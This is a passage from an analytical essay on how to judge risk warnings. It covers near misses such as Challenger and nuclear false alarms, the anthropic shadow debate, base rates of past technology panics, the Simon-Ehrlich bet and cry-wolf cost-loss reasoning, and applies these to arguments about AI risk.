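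The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group gradually comes to accept as normal something it once regarded as a defect. NASA's staff analysed the damage after each flight, found a reason to consider it acceptable, and used that decision as the starting point for the next one, so each safe landing changed their standards as well as their beliefs. Vaughan did not think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken their own rules.

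Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. American aviation regulators counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken through, and by that definition no engine had yet failed. If people can redefine harm as they go along, they can keep reporting that none has occurred.

The safe flights had also launched in warmer weather than Challenger did. On the evening before the launch, engineers worried about the cold, but the discussion of earlier flights concentrated on those with damaged rings, and damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission later included the flights without ring damage and found that damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any previous launch.

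### How people read a near miss

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suspected that people in general react as NASA did. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they proposed that people count a near miss as a success and so feel safer after one. In one experiment, participants judged a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission went well, some that it failed, and some that it escaped failure by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, and participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

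In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on how often a mission failed, and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. Their reaction is hard to justify, because people who already have good failure data learn little from a few lucky escapes that the data would lead them to expect. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the calculated risk from the risk people feel, and the extra paragraph lowered the felt risk.

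Homeowners seem to behave similarly. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from the 1970s on people who had escaped flood damage by luck and then became more likely to let their flood insurance lapse. If the water stopped at the doorstep, and the owner hadn't known it could get that far, the owner had more reason to keep the insurance after the flood than before.

### When a near miss should raise the alarm

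In a near miss, something goes wrong but does not end in disaster. Whether the bad news or the good news matters more depends on what people already knew.

Suppose that before the shuttle first flew, someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that the booster joint was badly designed. With a bad design, the joint's rings erode on 30 percent of flights, and one erosion in ten destroys the shuttle. With a good design, they erode on 2 percent of flights and never destroy it. The chance of a shuttle landing safely with an eroded ring is then 27 percent with the bad design and 2 percent with the good one. That is a likelihood ratio of 13.5, so after such a flight, belief in the bad design should rise from 10 percent to 60. The safe landing makes this only a couple of points lower than it would be after learning of the erosion alone. A flight that returned with perfect rings would have lowered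 the belief from 10 percent to 7.

After many such flights, everyone would know that the rings erode about 30 percent of the time, so another eroded ring would be no surprise. The only open question would be how often erosion leads to disaster. Each further safe landing would be slight evidence that it rarely does, provided the next launch were in similar conditions. When the first eroded rings appeared, NASA's officials reasoned as if they had already reached this stage.

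The argument about nuclear close calls involves the same two questions of how often things go wrong and how often that ends in disaster. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction, though he wasn't sure he was right. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the false alarm.

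Both incidents should raise estimates of how often warning systems give false alarms, but they differ as evidence about whether a future false alarm would be caught. In 1979 an independent check worked as its designers intended, and it would probably work again. In 1983 much depended on one man's judgment under pressure. Another officer might have reported the warning to his superiors, though they would still have had to believe it and order a launch. How near a miss was depends on how many safeguards remained and how likely each was to hold.

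A bare count of close calls is much less informative. Suppose a list has 20 since 1945, none of which led to nuclear war. One reader might conclude that the world has been lucky 20 times, and another that people always catch the mistake. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 22 chance that the next close call ends in war. At one close call every four years, that is a risk of about 1.1 percent a year. Ignoring the close calls and applying the rule to some 80 years without nuclear war gives 1.2 percent, so the list barely changes the estimate.

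Narrow escapes start to matter once there is evidence of how close they were. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, the crisis alone carried as much risk as several decades with a 1 percent chance of war each year. But the other incidents can't all have been so dangerous. If twenty crises had each carried a one in three chance of war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been only 0.03 percent. At 10 percent each, it would have been 12 percent, so avoiding war would have been lucky but plausible.

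### Would anyone be here to count?

A pessimist could reply to that last calculation that if one of the 20 close calls had killed everybody, nobody would be here to list them. Perhaps any survivor would see a history without such a catastrophe, however dangerous the world had been.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made this argument about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate such risks from how often the events have happened. But an event that destroys all observers, or prevents them from evolving, can't appear in any observer's past. The *anthropic shadow* is the part of possible history that nobody could look back on. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people systematically underestimate how often the deadliest catastrophes happen.

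If a supervolcano erupted on half of 1,000 Earth-like planets over some long period, and nine in ten eruptions wiped out all observers, observers would remain on 50 of the planets with an eruption and all 500 without one. Only 50 of those 550 planets, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their geological record, although the true rate was 50 percent. The gap would be larger if eruptions were more lethal.

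The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this produces a bias in estimates of risk. He replies that the argument overlooks survival itself as evidence. Suppose an eruption that kills everyone strikes half of all planets on a dangerous theory and a tenth on a safer one. Every survivor has a clean record on either theory, so once survival is taken as given, the record favors neither. But 500 planets in 1,000 survive on the dangerous theory and 900 on the safer one, so a survivor who began at even odds should lower the probability of the dangerous theory to 36 percent. An astronomer watching the planet from a safe distance would reach the same figure. Counting survival as evidence therefore cancels the effect of hearing only from survivors, and people can read the historical record in the ordinary way.

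We can learn from an observation even when the alternative was to observe nothing. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss.

The question is harder if the universe is so large that observers were bound to survive on some planets whichever theory is true. The fact that someone survived somewhere is then no evidence for either theory, and people have to decide how much more they learn from the survival of their own planet. An anthropic shadow, in which survivors underestimate a risk because no one is left to observe the worst outcomes, can return if they compare themselves only with other survivors and leave out everyone who lived before the danger struck. There seems little reason to leave those people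 out. Some risks also have a record that doesn't depend on survivors. The Moon's craters, for example, record billions of years of asteroid impacts that killed no one.

The dispute matters only for catastrophes that leave almost no survivors. If the eruptions on those 1,000 planets had each killed a tenth of the population, 47 percent of the people alive afterwards would have an eruption in their planet's history, close to the true rate of 50 percent. Laboratory leaks, reactor accidents and dam failures leave plenty of survivors. Most nuclear wars would too, so the lack of one since 1945 is ordinary evidence.

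## What does the record of past technology warnings show?

Critics of a warning can also cite past fears about other innovations. People once feared that coffee would bring down governments, trains would damage passengers' health, novels would corrupt the young and television would make children violent. All four became part of ordinary life, so critics conclude that people should discount fears about AI too. Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee, as the blogger algon33 noted in *The doomers were right* (2025).

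The argument is strongest as a claim about a *base rate*, the share of similar past cases in which something happened. Suppose someone collected 100 warnings that a new technology would do serious harm, and found that 10 had come true. Before looking into the next such warning, they should give it about a 10 percent chance of coming true, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence about the particular technology could raise that low starting estimate, but it would need a likelihood ratio of 9 just to bring the estimate to even odds.

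People can easily discount a warning twice, first by ignoring the alarm and then by lowering their estimate of the risk. If people panic about every new technology, harmful or not, their alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. Lowering the estimate because people are frightened treats their fear as evidence of safety. Someone who thinks that a tenth of new technologies do serious harm should still give this one a 10 percent chance after hearing the alarm.

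### Coffee and halibut

Scott Alexander finds the coffee comparison so weak that he has trouble believing anyone means it. He likens it to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly thought halibut weren't. In a better version of the argument, the coffee story may be meant to remind people of many other needless panics. But people can just as easily recall tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which they worried about too little. Anyone who relies on the pattern has to show that needless panics outnumber neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts anyone has.

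Alexander also points out that the value of an example depends on how someone found it. If a historian picked a past alarm at random and it turned out to be false, that would be slight evidence that false alarms are common. If a critic went looking for a false alarm and found the one about coffee, that shows only that at least one exists. He admits that his own side also chooses its examples selectively. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recount how Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but it hardly makes superintelligence more likely.

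The halibut joke slightly misrepresents the base-rate version of the argument. Beliefs about fish have nothing to do with AI, but warnings about new technologies may share a cause, such as a general dislike of change. If they do, the accuracy of past warnings is relevant to the next one. The first difficulty in measuring that accuracy is deciding which of the old warnings were wrong.

### Right about the change, wrong about the ruin

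Charles II of England tried to close the country's coffeehouses in 1675 because he thought people were spreading sedition in them. They were, and Alexander notes that coffeehouse organising contributed to the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and later to the French Revolution. algon33 lists other mocked warnings that came true: machines put textile workers out of work, books made people worse at reciting epic poems from memory, and television and the internet damaged people's ability to read complex works.

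The evidence for these claims is uneven. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1820 and about 43,000 by 1850, so the warning about machines was correct for that trade. algon33 offers no data for the claim about television and reading.

A critic can accept every example on the list and still object that only the small predictions came true. Coffeehouses helped rebels, for example, but society survived. algon33 concedes that the prophets got many details wrong, that the ruin was smaller than they expected, and that the benefits were worth it. On this reading, the lesson would be that AI will take some people's jobs and change how everyone reads and thinks, but won't kill them. However, nobody seems to have made a careful case that trains would wipe out humanity, so whether warnings about trains came true has little bearing on the claim that AI would.

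The list weakens the version of the argument from history that treats every old fear as ridiculous. It also shows that a count of past warnings can support either side, depending on how each warning is interpreted. For example, the coffee warning was true if it meant that coffeehouses would help rebels, but false if it meant that the social order would collapse.

### Fears that faded

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, which many consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink." Few parents today would object to a child listening to a radio play.

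In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) uses Preston's study to introduce a pattern that she traces through novels, radio, television and social media. In her account, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory from studying the last technology. Before they can finish, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

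If she is right, the fact that a fear faded is poor evidence that it was unfounded. Parents would probably have stopped worrying about radio once their children had televisions, whether or not radio had done any harm. Research didn't settle whether the fears about television were justified, either. An early British study found that television did not make children more aggressive, but an American task force later named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour.

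Orben's history also partly supports the critics. Adults have made nearly the same complaint about very different media, which suggests that the complaint depends more on the adults than on the medium. That is a good reason to treat public alarm as weak evidence of danger. But her cases all concern young people's leisure, and the people who raised the alarm were mostly parents, doctors and commentators, whereas some of the people most worried about AI have built it.

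### How many false alarms were false?

Regulatory decisions are better documented than public mood. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner examined 88 cases that people had called false alarms. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, though most came from a few authors. They checked each case against scientific reviews and counted it as a false alarm only if authorities had acted against the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

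Only four of the 88 qualified. Hansen and Tickner describe them in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*:

- The United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against swine flu in 1976, and the epidemic never came.
- It required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977.
- Its food regulator was reluctant to allow irradiation, which kills germs in food.
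- Its farmers planted extra corn in 1971 to make up for a blight that did not return.

About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged some high-altitude forests. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included cases where the critics had considered only one of several risks, or where removing one danger would have created another.

Coffee is also on the list, for a supposed link with pancreatic cancer. Hansen and Tickner don't count it as a false alarm because no government acted on it. They treat the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism the same way, although large studies have found no such link. Their definition makes sense for judging regulators, but it means "four in 88" greatly understates how often the warnings themselves were wrong.

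The count of real risks is also open to dispute. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the researchers had labelled some risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In his view, they had treated reported statistical associations as proven causes, and regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Such criteria could make a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

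Even if Cox were right about half of the "real" risks, one in six of the cases would still have been a genuine danger, which is a lot for a list of supposed mistakes. But the 88 cases were not a random sample, so we can't treat that fraction as the accuracy rate of warnings in general.

The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late Lessons*, published in 2001, has the opposite bias. All its case studies were dangers that people neglected despite warnings. One was asbestos, which a British factory inspector reported as harmful in 1898 but Britain did not ban completely until 1999. The editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. Their evidence can't establish that ratio because it comes from two collections with different rules for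 what to include.

### Scoring a list made in advance

Studies of technology forecasts avoid some of this trouble when they start with a complete list of predictions written in advance. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, reports that fewer than half of these forecasts were good and timely, though about 80 percent of those in computing and communications were.

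Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts from experts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, while those from quantitative methods were the most accurate about when. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect a development too late as too early, which counts against the idea that forecasters habitually expect technology too soon.

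Kahn and Wiener forecast what technology would be able to do, but a warning also requires predicting the harm it would cause. Their record gives some reason to trust predictions that computers will become more capable, but none to trust predictions about the consequences.

Scoring also leaves out forecasts that are too vague to check. A 2012 study for the US Defense Department warned against forecasts without dates, metrics or testable events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). If the vaguest forecasters are never counted, published accuracy rates describe only the more careful ones.

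### Squeezed or starved

Warnings about a risk trajectory extrapolate from a trend. The most precise example is from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that passed three weeks ago. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that the population is about 8.3 billion and that many governments now worry about low birth rates.

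The formula was more accurate than its conclusion suggests, and anyone who checked it against actual population figures would have found it roughly right for 40 years. It put the world's population at roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until the predicted doomsday. For 2000 that gives 6.7 billion, not far above the true figure of about 6.2 billion. But for 2020 it gives 26 billion, more than three times the true figure of 7.9 billion.

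The prediction failed because couples began having fewer children. Thomas Malthus had made a similar mistake around 1800, when he took a stage of rapid population growth for a permanent law. The historian Bret Devereaux explains in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) that Malthus was writing early in a transition that begins with falling death rates and rapid growth.

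In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s, according to Air & Space's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Famines in that decade killed a few million. India, which Ehrlich had thought beyond help, used new wheat varieties and more fertiliser to raise its harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The farming changes that proved his forecast wrong were already under way when the book came out.

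### The wager

The economist Julian Simon thought people would keep responding this way. When a material becomes expensive, they use less of it, look for new supplies, find substitutes and recycle. In 1980 he offered to bet Ehrlich that the prices of any raw materials Ehrlich picked would not rise. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 the inflation-adjusted prices of all five had fallen, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

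Ehrlich would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet in 61.6 percent of the ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008, according to *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010), though many people treat Simon's win as proof that resources are not running out. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski, 2022) reports almost the same result from simulated repeats of the bet. In Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy compared the prices with workers' wages instead of with other prices. They also tried leaving out the years when the United States was at war, because the original contract would have cancelled the bet in wartime.

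| Way of scoring the bet | Simon's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Prices after inflation, 1900–2008 (Kiel and colleagues) | 38% |
| Simulated repeats (Emmett and Grabowski) | 37% |
| Prices relative to wages, 1900–2019 (Pooley and Tupy) | 54% |
| Prices relative to wages, without war years (Pooley and Tupy) | 70% |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because the 99 periods in the first row overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades.

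The original bet was weak evidence against Ehrlich's theory of scarcity. Suppose Simon would have had a 20 percent chance of winning if Ehrlich had been right. Over the actual century, in which the metals did not run out, Simon would have won 38 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 38, or 0.53, so by Bayes' rule, someone who began at even odds should have lowered their belief in Ehrlich's theory to 34 percent.

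Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that each man would have won about half the time if they had bet on each metal separately in each calendar decade. The long-run record is much more informative than these decade-by-decade results. Metal prices, adjusted for inflation, are not much different from those of 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Ehrlich's theory implied that such growth in demand would raise prices.

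Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a rematch. Ehrlich wanted to bet on physical measures such as global temperature, while Simon wanted measures of human welfare. According to the figures in *Truth Serum*, Simon would have won on all of his measures except skin cancer. Ehrlich would have won on temperature.

### Two warnings that held up

Projections of the warming that Ehrlich wanted to bet on are the best-tested extrapolations. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with observed temperatures up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too high and three were too low.

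A climate projection combines physics, which is the core claim, with a guess about future emissions, which is an auxiliary assumption. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by asking how much warming each model predicted for a given change in the atmosphere's heat-trapping effect, and found that 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Blaming the emissions assumptions was fair here because the modellers had published them in advance, so anyone could check them.

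One of the three projections that still failed came from a 1971 paper warning that dust and smoke might bring on an ice age. The projections earned an average skill score of 69 percent, according to the Marshall Independent's *Climate simulations are mostly accurate, study finds* (2019). A score of zero would mean a model did no better than predicting no change. The scores apply only to temperature, though, and don't test forecasts of how much damage the warming would do.

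The warning about antibiotics came true faster. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture of December 1945 that people who took too little of it would breed resistant microbes. He had seen low doses produce resistance in the laboratory. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14 percent in 1946 to 59 percent in 1948. Fleming was only partly right about the cause. Most of the resistant bacteria already made an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and they spread because the drug killed their competitors. In 2019 resistant infections killed about 1.27 million people worldwide. But most antibiotics still work for most patients, and infections have not become completely untreatable again, as some doctors have feared they would.

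### Why some trends continued

Fleming and the climate modellers had measured the process that would cause the harm, whereas von Foerster had only fitted a curve to past population figures. However well the curve fit, it gave him no evidence that couples would go on having as many children as it required. But a measured mechanism isn't enough by itself. Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine failed even though he was right that people need food and that there would be many more of them.

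He overlooked how people would respond to scarcity. Farmers could profit by growing more wheat, and companies by finding more copper. With carbon dioxide and antibiotics, the incentives make the problem worse, because someone who burns coal or takes an unnecessary pill gets the benefit while others bear most of the harm. Bacteria also evolve, so that threat adapts as well as the people facing it.

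A critic who expects people to solve the problem in time should be able to say who would solve it and what they would gain. This is a better test of a new warning than its resemblance to past warnings about coffee. AI developers have a strong reason to fix obvious mistakes in their products, because those mistakes lose them customers, but a weaker reason to prevent harms that would fall mainly on strangers.

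A definite prediction also lets other people check whether the forecaster was right, though it doesn't make the forecaster more likely to be right, as von Foerster's prediction of doomsday on a particular Friday shows. Hausfather and colleagues could score temperature projections because the projections gave numbers for each year, but nobody could do the same for a warning that novels would corrupt the young.

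### Which past cases are like this one?

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which someone calculates a base rate. Any new case belongs to many such sets, which often have different base rates. This is the *reference class problem*. AI is a new consumer technology, like radio. It is also a technology that some of its inventors call dangerous, like nuclear weapons, and a source of predictions about the end of the world, like many religious movements. No rule of probability determines which of these classes to use.

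A prediction can fail even when several classes of past cases support it. When swine flu appeared among soldiers in New Jersey in January 1976, American officials had good historical reasons to expect an epidemic. Every new flu strain until then had caused one. Epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due in about 1977. One theory also held that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and the Spanish flu had struck nearly 60 years earlier. All three patterns rested on a handful of cases. The government vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, and no epidemic came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of danger.

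Choosing a class is harder because people often remember failed warnings better than correct ones. Once everybody accepts a warning, it becomes a safety rule and people forget that it was ever a forecast. Hardly anyone could name Lucy Deane, the inspector who was right about asbestos. By contrast, Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* sold three million copies, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* some 20 times, according to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth*. He died in March 2026, and Demsas (2026) was still attacking a tribute to him that December in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*.

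Suppose 50 of 100 past warnings were true, and people remember 40 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the true ones. They will recall 20 false warnings and 5 true ones, and conclude that 80 percent of warnings are false. Warnings that led to a successful remedy, such as the one about the ozone layer, make the error worse if people count them as false.

### From ordinary harm to extinction

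The record supports a rough starting probability for warnings of ordinary harms. Between a sixth and a third of the alleged false alarms that Hansen and colleagues examined were real dangers, depending on how far one accepts Cox's criticism. Because these cases were chosen from warnings already called false, a more neutral selection would probably have contained more real dangers. A specific warning that scientists and regulators take seriously should therefore start with a probability at least that high. This applies to warnings that AI will help criminals or put particular groups out of work, and 2 percent is much too low a starting point for them, even though some past fears, such as the fear of coffee, were unfounded. There is no comparable figure for panics about children and media, because so few of them were ever resolved.

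The record supports almost no figure for the chance that a new warning of human extinction is true. If people have seriously warned of extinction from ten technologies and all ten warnings were false, Laplace's rule of succession gives the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of being true. But ten failures are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to one in four. Adding 1,000 failed religious prophecies to the class would cut Laplace's figure to about 1 in 1,000, but that assumes a prophecy and an engineering argument are the same sort of thing. Some of the ten warnings might also still come true, since nuclear weapons, for example, still exist.

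None of this makes extinction likely, but it means that both the people who predict it and the people who dismiss it have to rely on evidence about the technology itself. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Studying earlier scares about explosives would not have helped. Hans Bethe and others calculated how fast burning air would lose energy and found that it would cool before the fire could spread.

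## When should a failed warning lower trust in the person who gave it?

Hardly anyone who heard of Teller's fear could have repeated Bethe's calculation. Most people have to judge a new danger partly by what others tell them, so a failed warning gives them reason to reconsider both how great the danger is and how far to trust the person who warned of it. If they confuse the two, they may dismiss a real danger because someone unreliable once predicted it.

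### Penny's listener

Alexander's example of Penny Panic shows how to keep the two apart. Penny gives a 90 percent chance that elections will end during a given term, while her listener's own estimate is 0.00001 percent. The listener at first thinks both estimates are equally likely to be right, and so starts at 45 percent. After three terms in which elections survive, the listener's estimate falls to 0.09 percent.

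The fall is steep because each safe term was almost certain if the listener's figure was right, but had only a 10 percent chance if Penny's was. Each safe term therefore cuts the odds that she is right to a tenth of what they were. After three terms the odds are 1 to 1,000, and a thousandth of her 90 percent is 0.09 percent.

The table compares this Penny with a milder one who says 2 percent. "Trust" is the probability that her figure is right and the listener's is wrong.

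| Safe terms | Trust in Penny if she said 90% | Listener's forecast for the next term | Trust in Penny if she said 2% | Listener's forecast for the next term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 8% | 49.5% | 0.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 48.5% | 0.97% |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.00001% | 45% | 0.9% |

The milder Penny loses little trust because she said all along that elections would very probably survive.

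After ten terms, the listener who heard the 90 percent forecast is back at 0.00001 percent, the estimate they would have held without meeting Penny. If their own estimate had been 10 percent, three safe terms would have brought them back to about 10 percent, and Penny's mistakes could not have lowered it further. (If they were also unsure of the 10 percent, the safe terms would count as ordinary evidence against it.) Astral Codex Ten's advice to a listener who stops trusting her is to "downdate back to your original number."

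### Forecasts and alarms

Penny made a forecast when she said that something would happen. Many people who give warnings are instead raising an alarm, claiming only that something is likely enough to act on. An alarm, unlike a forecast, may have been right even if nothing happens.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use Aesop's fable to explain how likely is likely enough. Suppose the villagers pay a cost C in lost work whenever they run to help the shepherd boy, and a wolf that finds the flock undefended does damage L. If the probability of a wolf is p, staying at home costs them p × L on average, while running up the hill costs C whether or not there is a wolf. The boy should therefore raise the alarm when p × L is greater than C, or:

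p > C ÷ L

Roulston and Smith put the cost of responding to an alarm at $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10. If a wolf comes and nobody responds, the villagers lose three sheep at $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false without his having made any mistake, yet the villagers in the fable gave up on him after two or three. This assumes that the villagers always save the sheep when they respond. If they arrived in time for only half the attacks, the boy should wait for a 20 percent chance.

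By the same rule, people sensibly buy fire extinguishers for houses that will probably never burn. *A small chance of disaster* uses that example to criticise climate scientists for focusing on likely outcomes, when an unlikely one may matter more to the decision.

Katja Grace, who supplied Carlsmith's river example, defends frequent alarms in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* (2026), a post on her blog World Spirit Sock Puppet. She argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless trip up the hill, it is worth accepting up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one attack. Including the trip to stop the attack, that makes a hundred trips, which together are as bad as losing the flock.

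Several people have asked Grace whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about an early GPT model. She knew of nobody who had, though OpenAI had voiced concern about misuse of GPT-2. But she came to think that answering this way was a mistake, because she was accepting that even one false alarm would be shameful. She suspects that people who see real risks in AI keep quiet for fear of losing their credibility before the next danger.

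### How many false alarms are too many?

If a person warns only of unlikely events, most of those events won't happen even if the warnings are sound. Grace sees that this argument could excuse any alarmist, even for "arbitrarily many alarms," so she proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them.

Judging people by their record of warnings can take a long time. Suppose the boy who cries wolf says each time that there is a 1 percent chance of a wolf. If he is right about the odds, there is still a 37 percent chance that his first ninety-nine alarms will all be false. If he says 10 percent each time and is right, there is only a 4 percent chance of thirty false alarms in a row, so the villagers should start to doubt him well before the thirtieth.

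An alarm without a stated probability is harder to score, but the cost-loss rule gives the minimum probability that would justify it. A boy who asks the villagers to spend $60 to protect $600 worth of sheep is implying at least a 10 percent chance of a wolf. After thirty false alarms, he may say he only meant one in a thousand. That would excuse his record, but the expected loss would then be 60 cents, so he should never have asked them to spend $60. The villagers can't make this calculation if he says only that something will come for the sheep one day. No number of quiet nights would refute that warning, but it also gives them no reason to act tonight.

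The time spent responding to warnings also adds up, and it is often other people's time. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. If the boy who cried wolf owns the sheep but his neighbours lose the time, they will want fewer alarms than he does.

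How often it is worth raising an alarm therefore depends on what people would have to do in response. If one villager could check the hill for $6 and still have time to fetch the others, a chance of about 1 percent would justify the trip. Alexander's argument for caution about AI is mostly an argument for checks of this kind. Someone who wants to halt a technology for a year is asking for much more, which only a higher probability or a much larger potential loss would justify.

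*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves out this side of the calculation. The boy announces a 5 percent chance of a wolf three days in a row. The villagers find no wolf on the first two days, decide that he is an alarmist and stay at home on the third, when a wolf eats them all. They were wrong to think he had failed, because his own figure implied a 90 percent chance of two days without a wolf. If only three sheep had been at stake, the villagers would have been right, by Roulston and Smith's figures, to ignore a 5 percent alarm from the start, but they should have responded because their own lives were at risk.

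One reader of the parable pointed out that the boy might be shouting "wolf" whenever he thinks there is a 5 percent chance of one, without telling the villagers the odds. They would then learn to ignore him, as people ignore car alarms.

### Do audiences stop listening?

If they do, a forecaster who follows the cost-loss rule exactly may save fewer people than one who warns less often. Roulston and Smith worked through a simple case in which forecasts of every probability are equally common and responding costs almost nothing. They assumed that if forecasters warn whenever the probability is above t, a share t of the public will respond. The share of losses that the warnings prevent is then:

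t × (1 − t²)

With a threshold of 10 percent, the warnings cover 99 percent of the expected losses, but only a tenth of people respond, so they prevent about 10 percent of those losses. At the best threshold, 58 percent, the warnings cover only two-thirds of the losses but prevent 38 percent, because far more people act on them. Britain's Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60 percent, for its early warnings of severe weather.

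Roulston and Smith chose that response rate for simplicity and noted that little was known about the real one. Most of the evidence comes from tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

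Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. Yet people had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two out of ten, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. It is hard to see how false alarms that people hadn't noticed could have made them complacent, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

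A larger study did not find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where the average respondent lived in a county with a false-alarm rate of nearly 90 percent. A county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people remember taking shelter during a false alarm. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent of respondents agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 44 percent agreed that they would be more critical of it.

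Failing to warn can also lower trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people trusted the weather service less both after false alarms and after tornadoes it had failed to predict.

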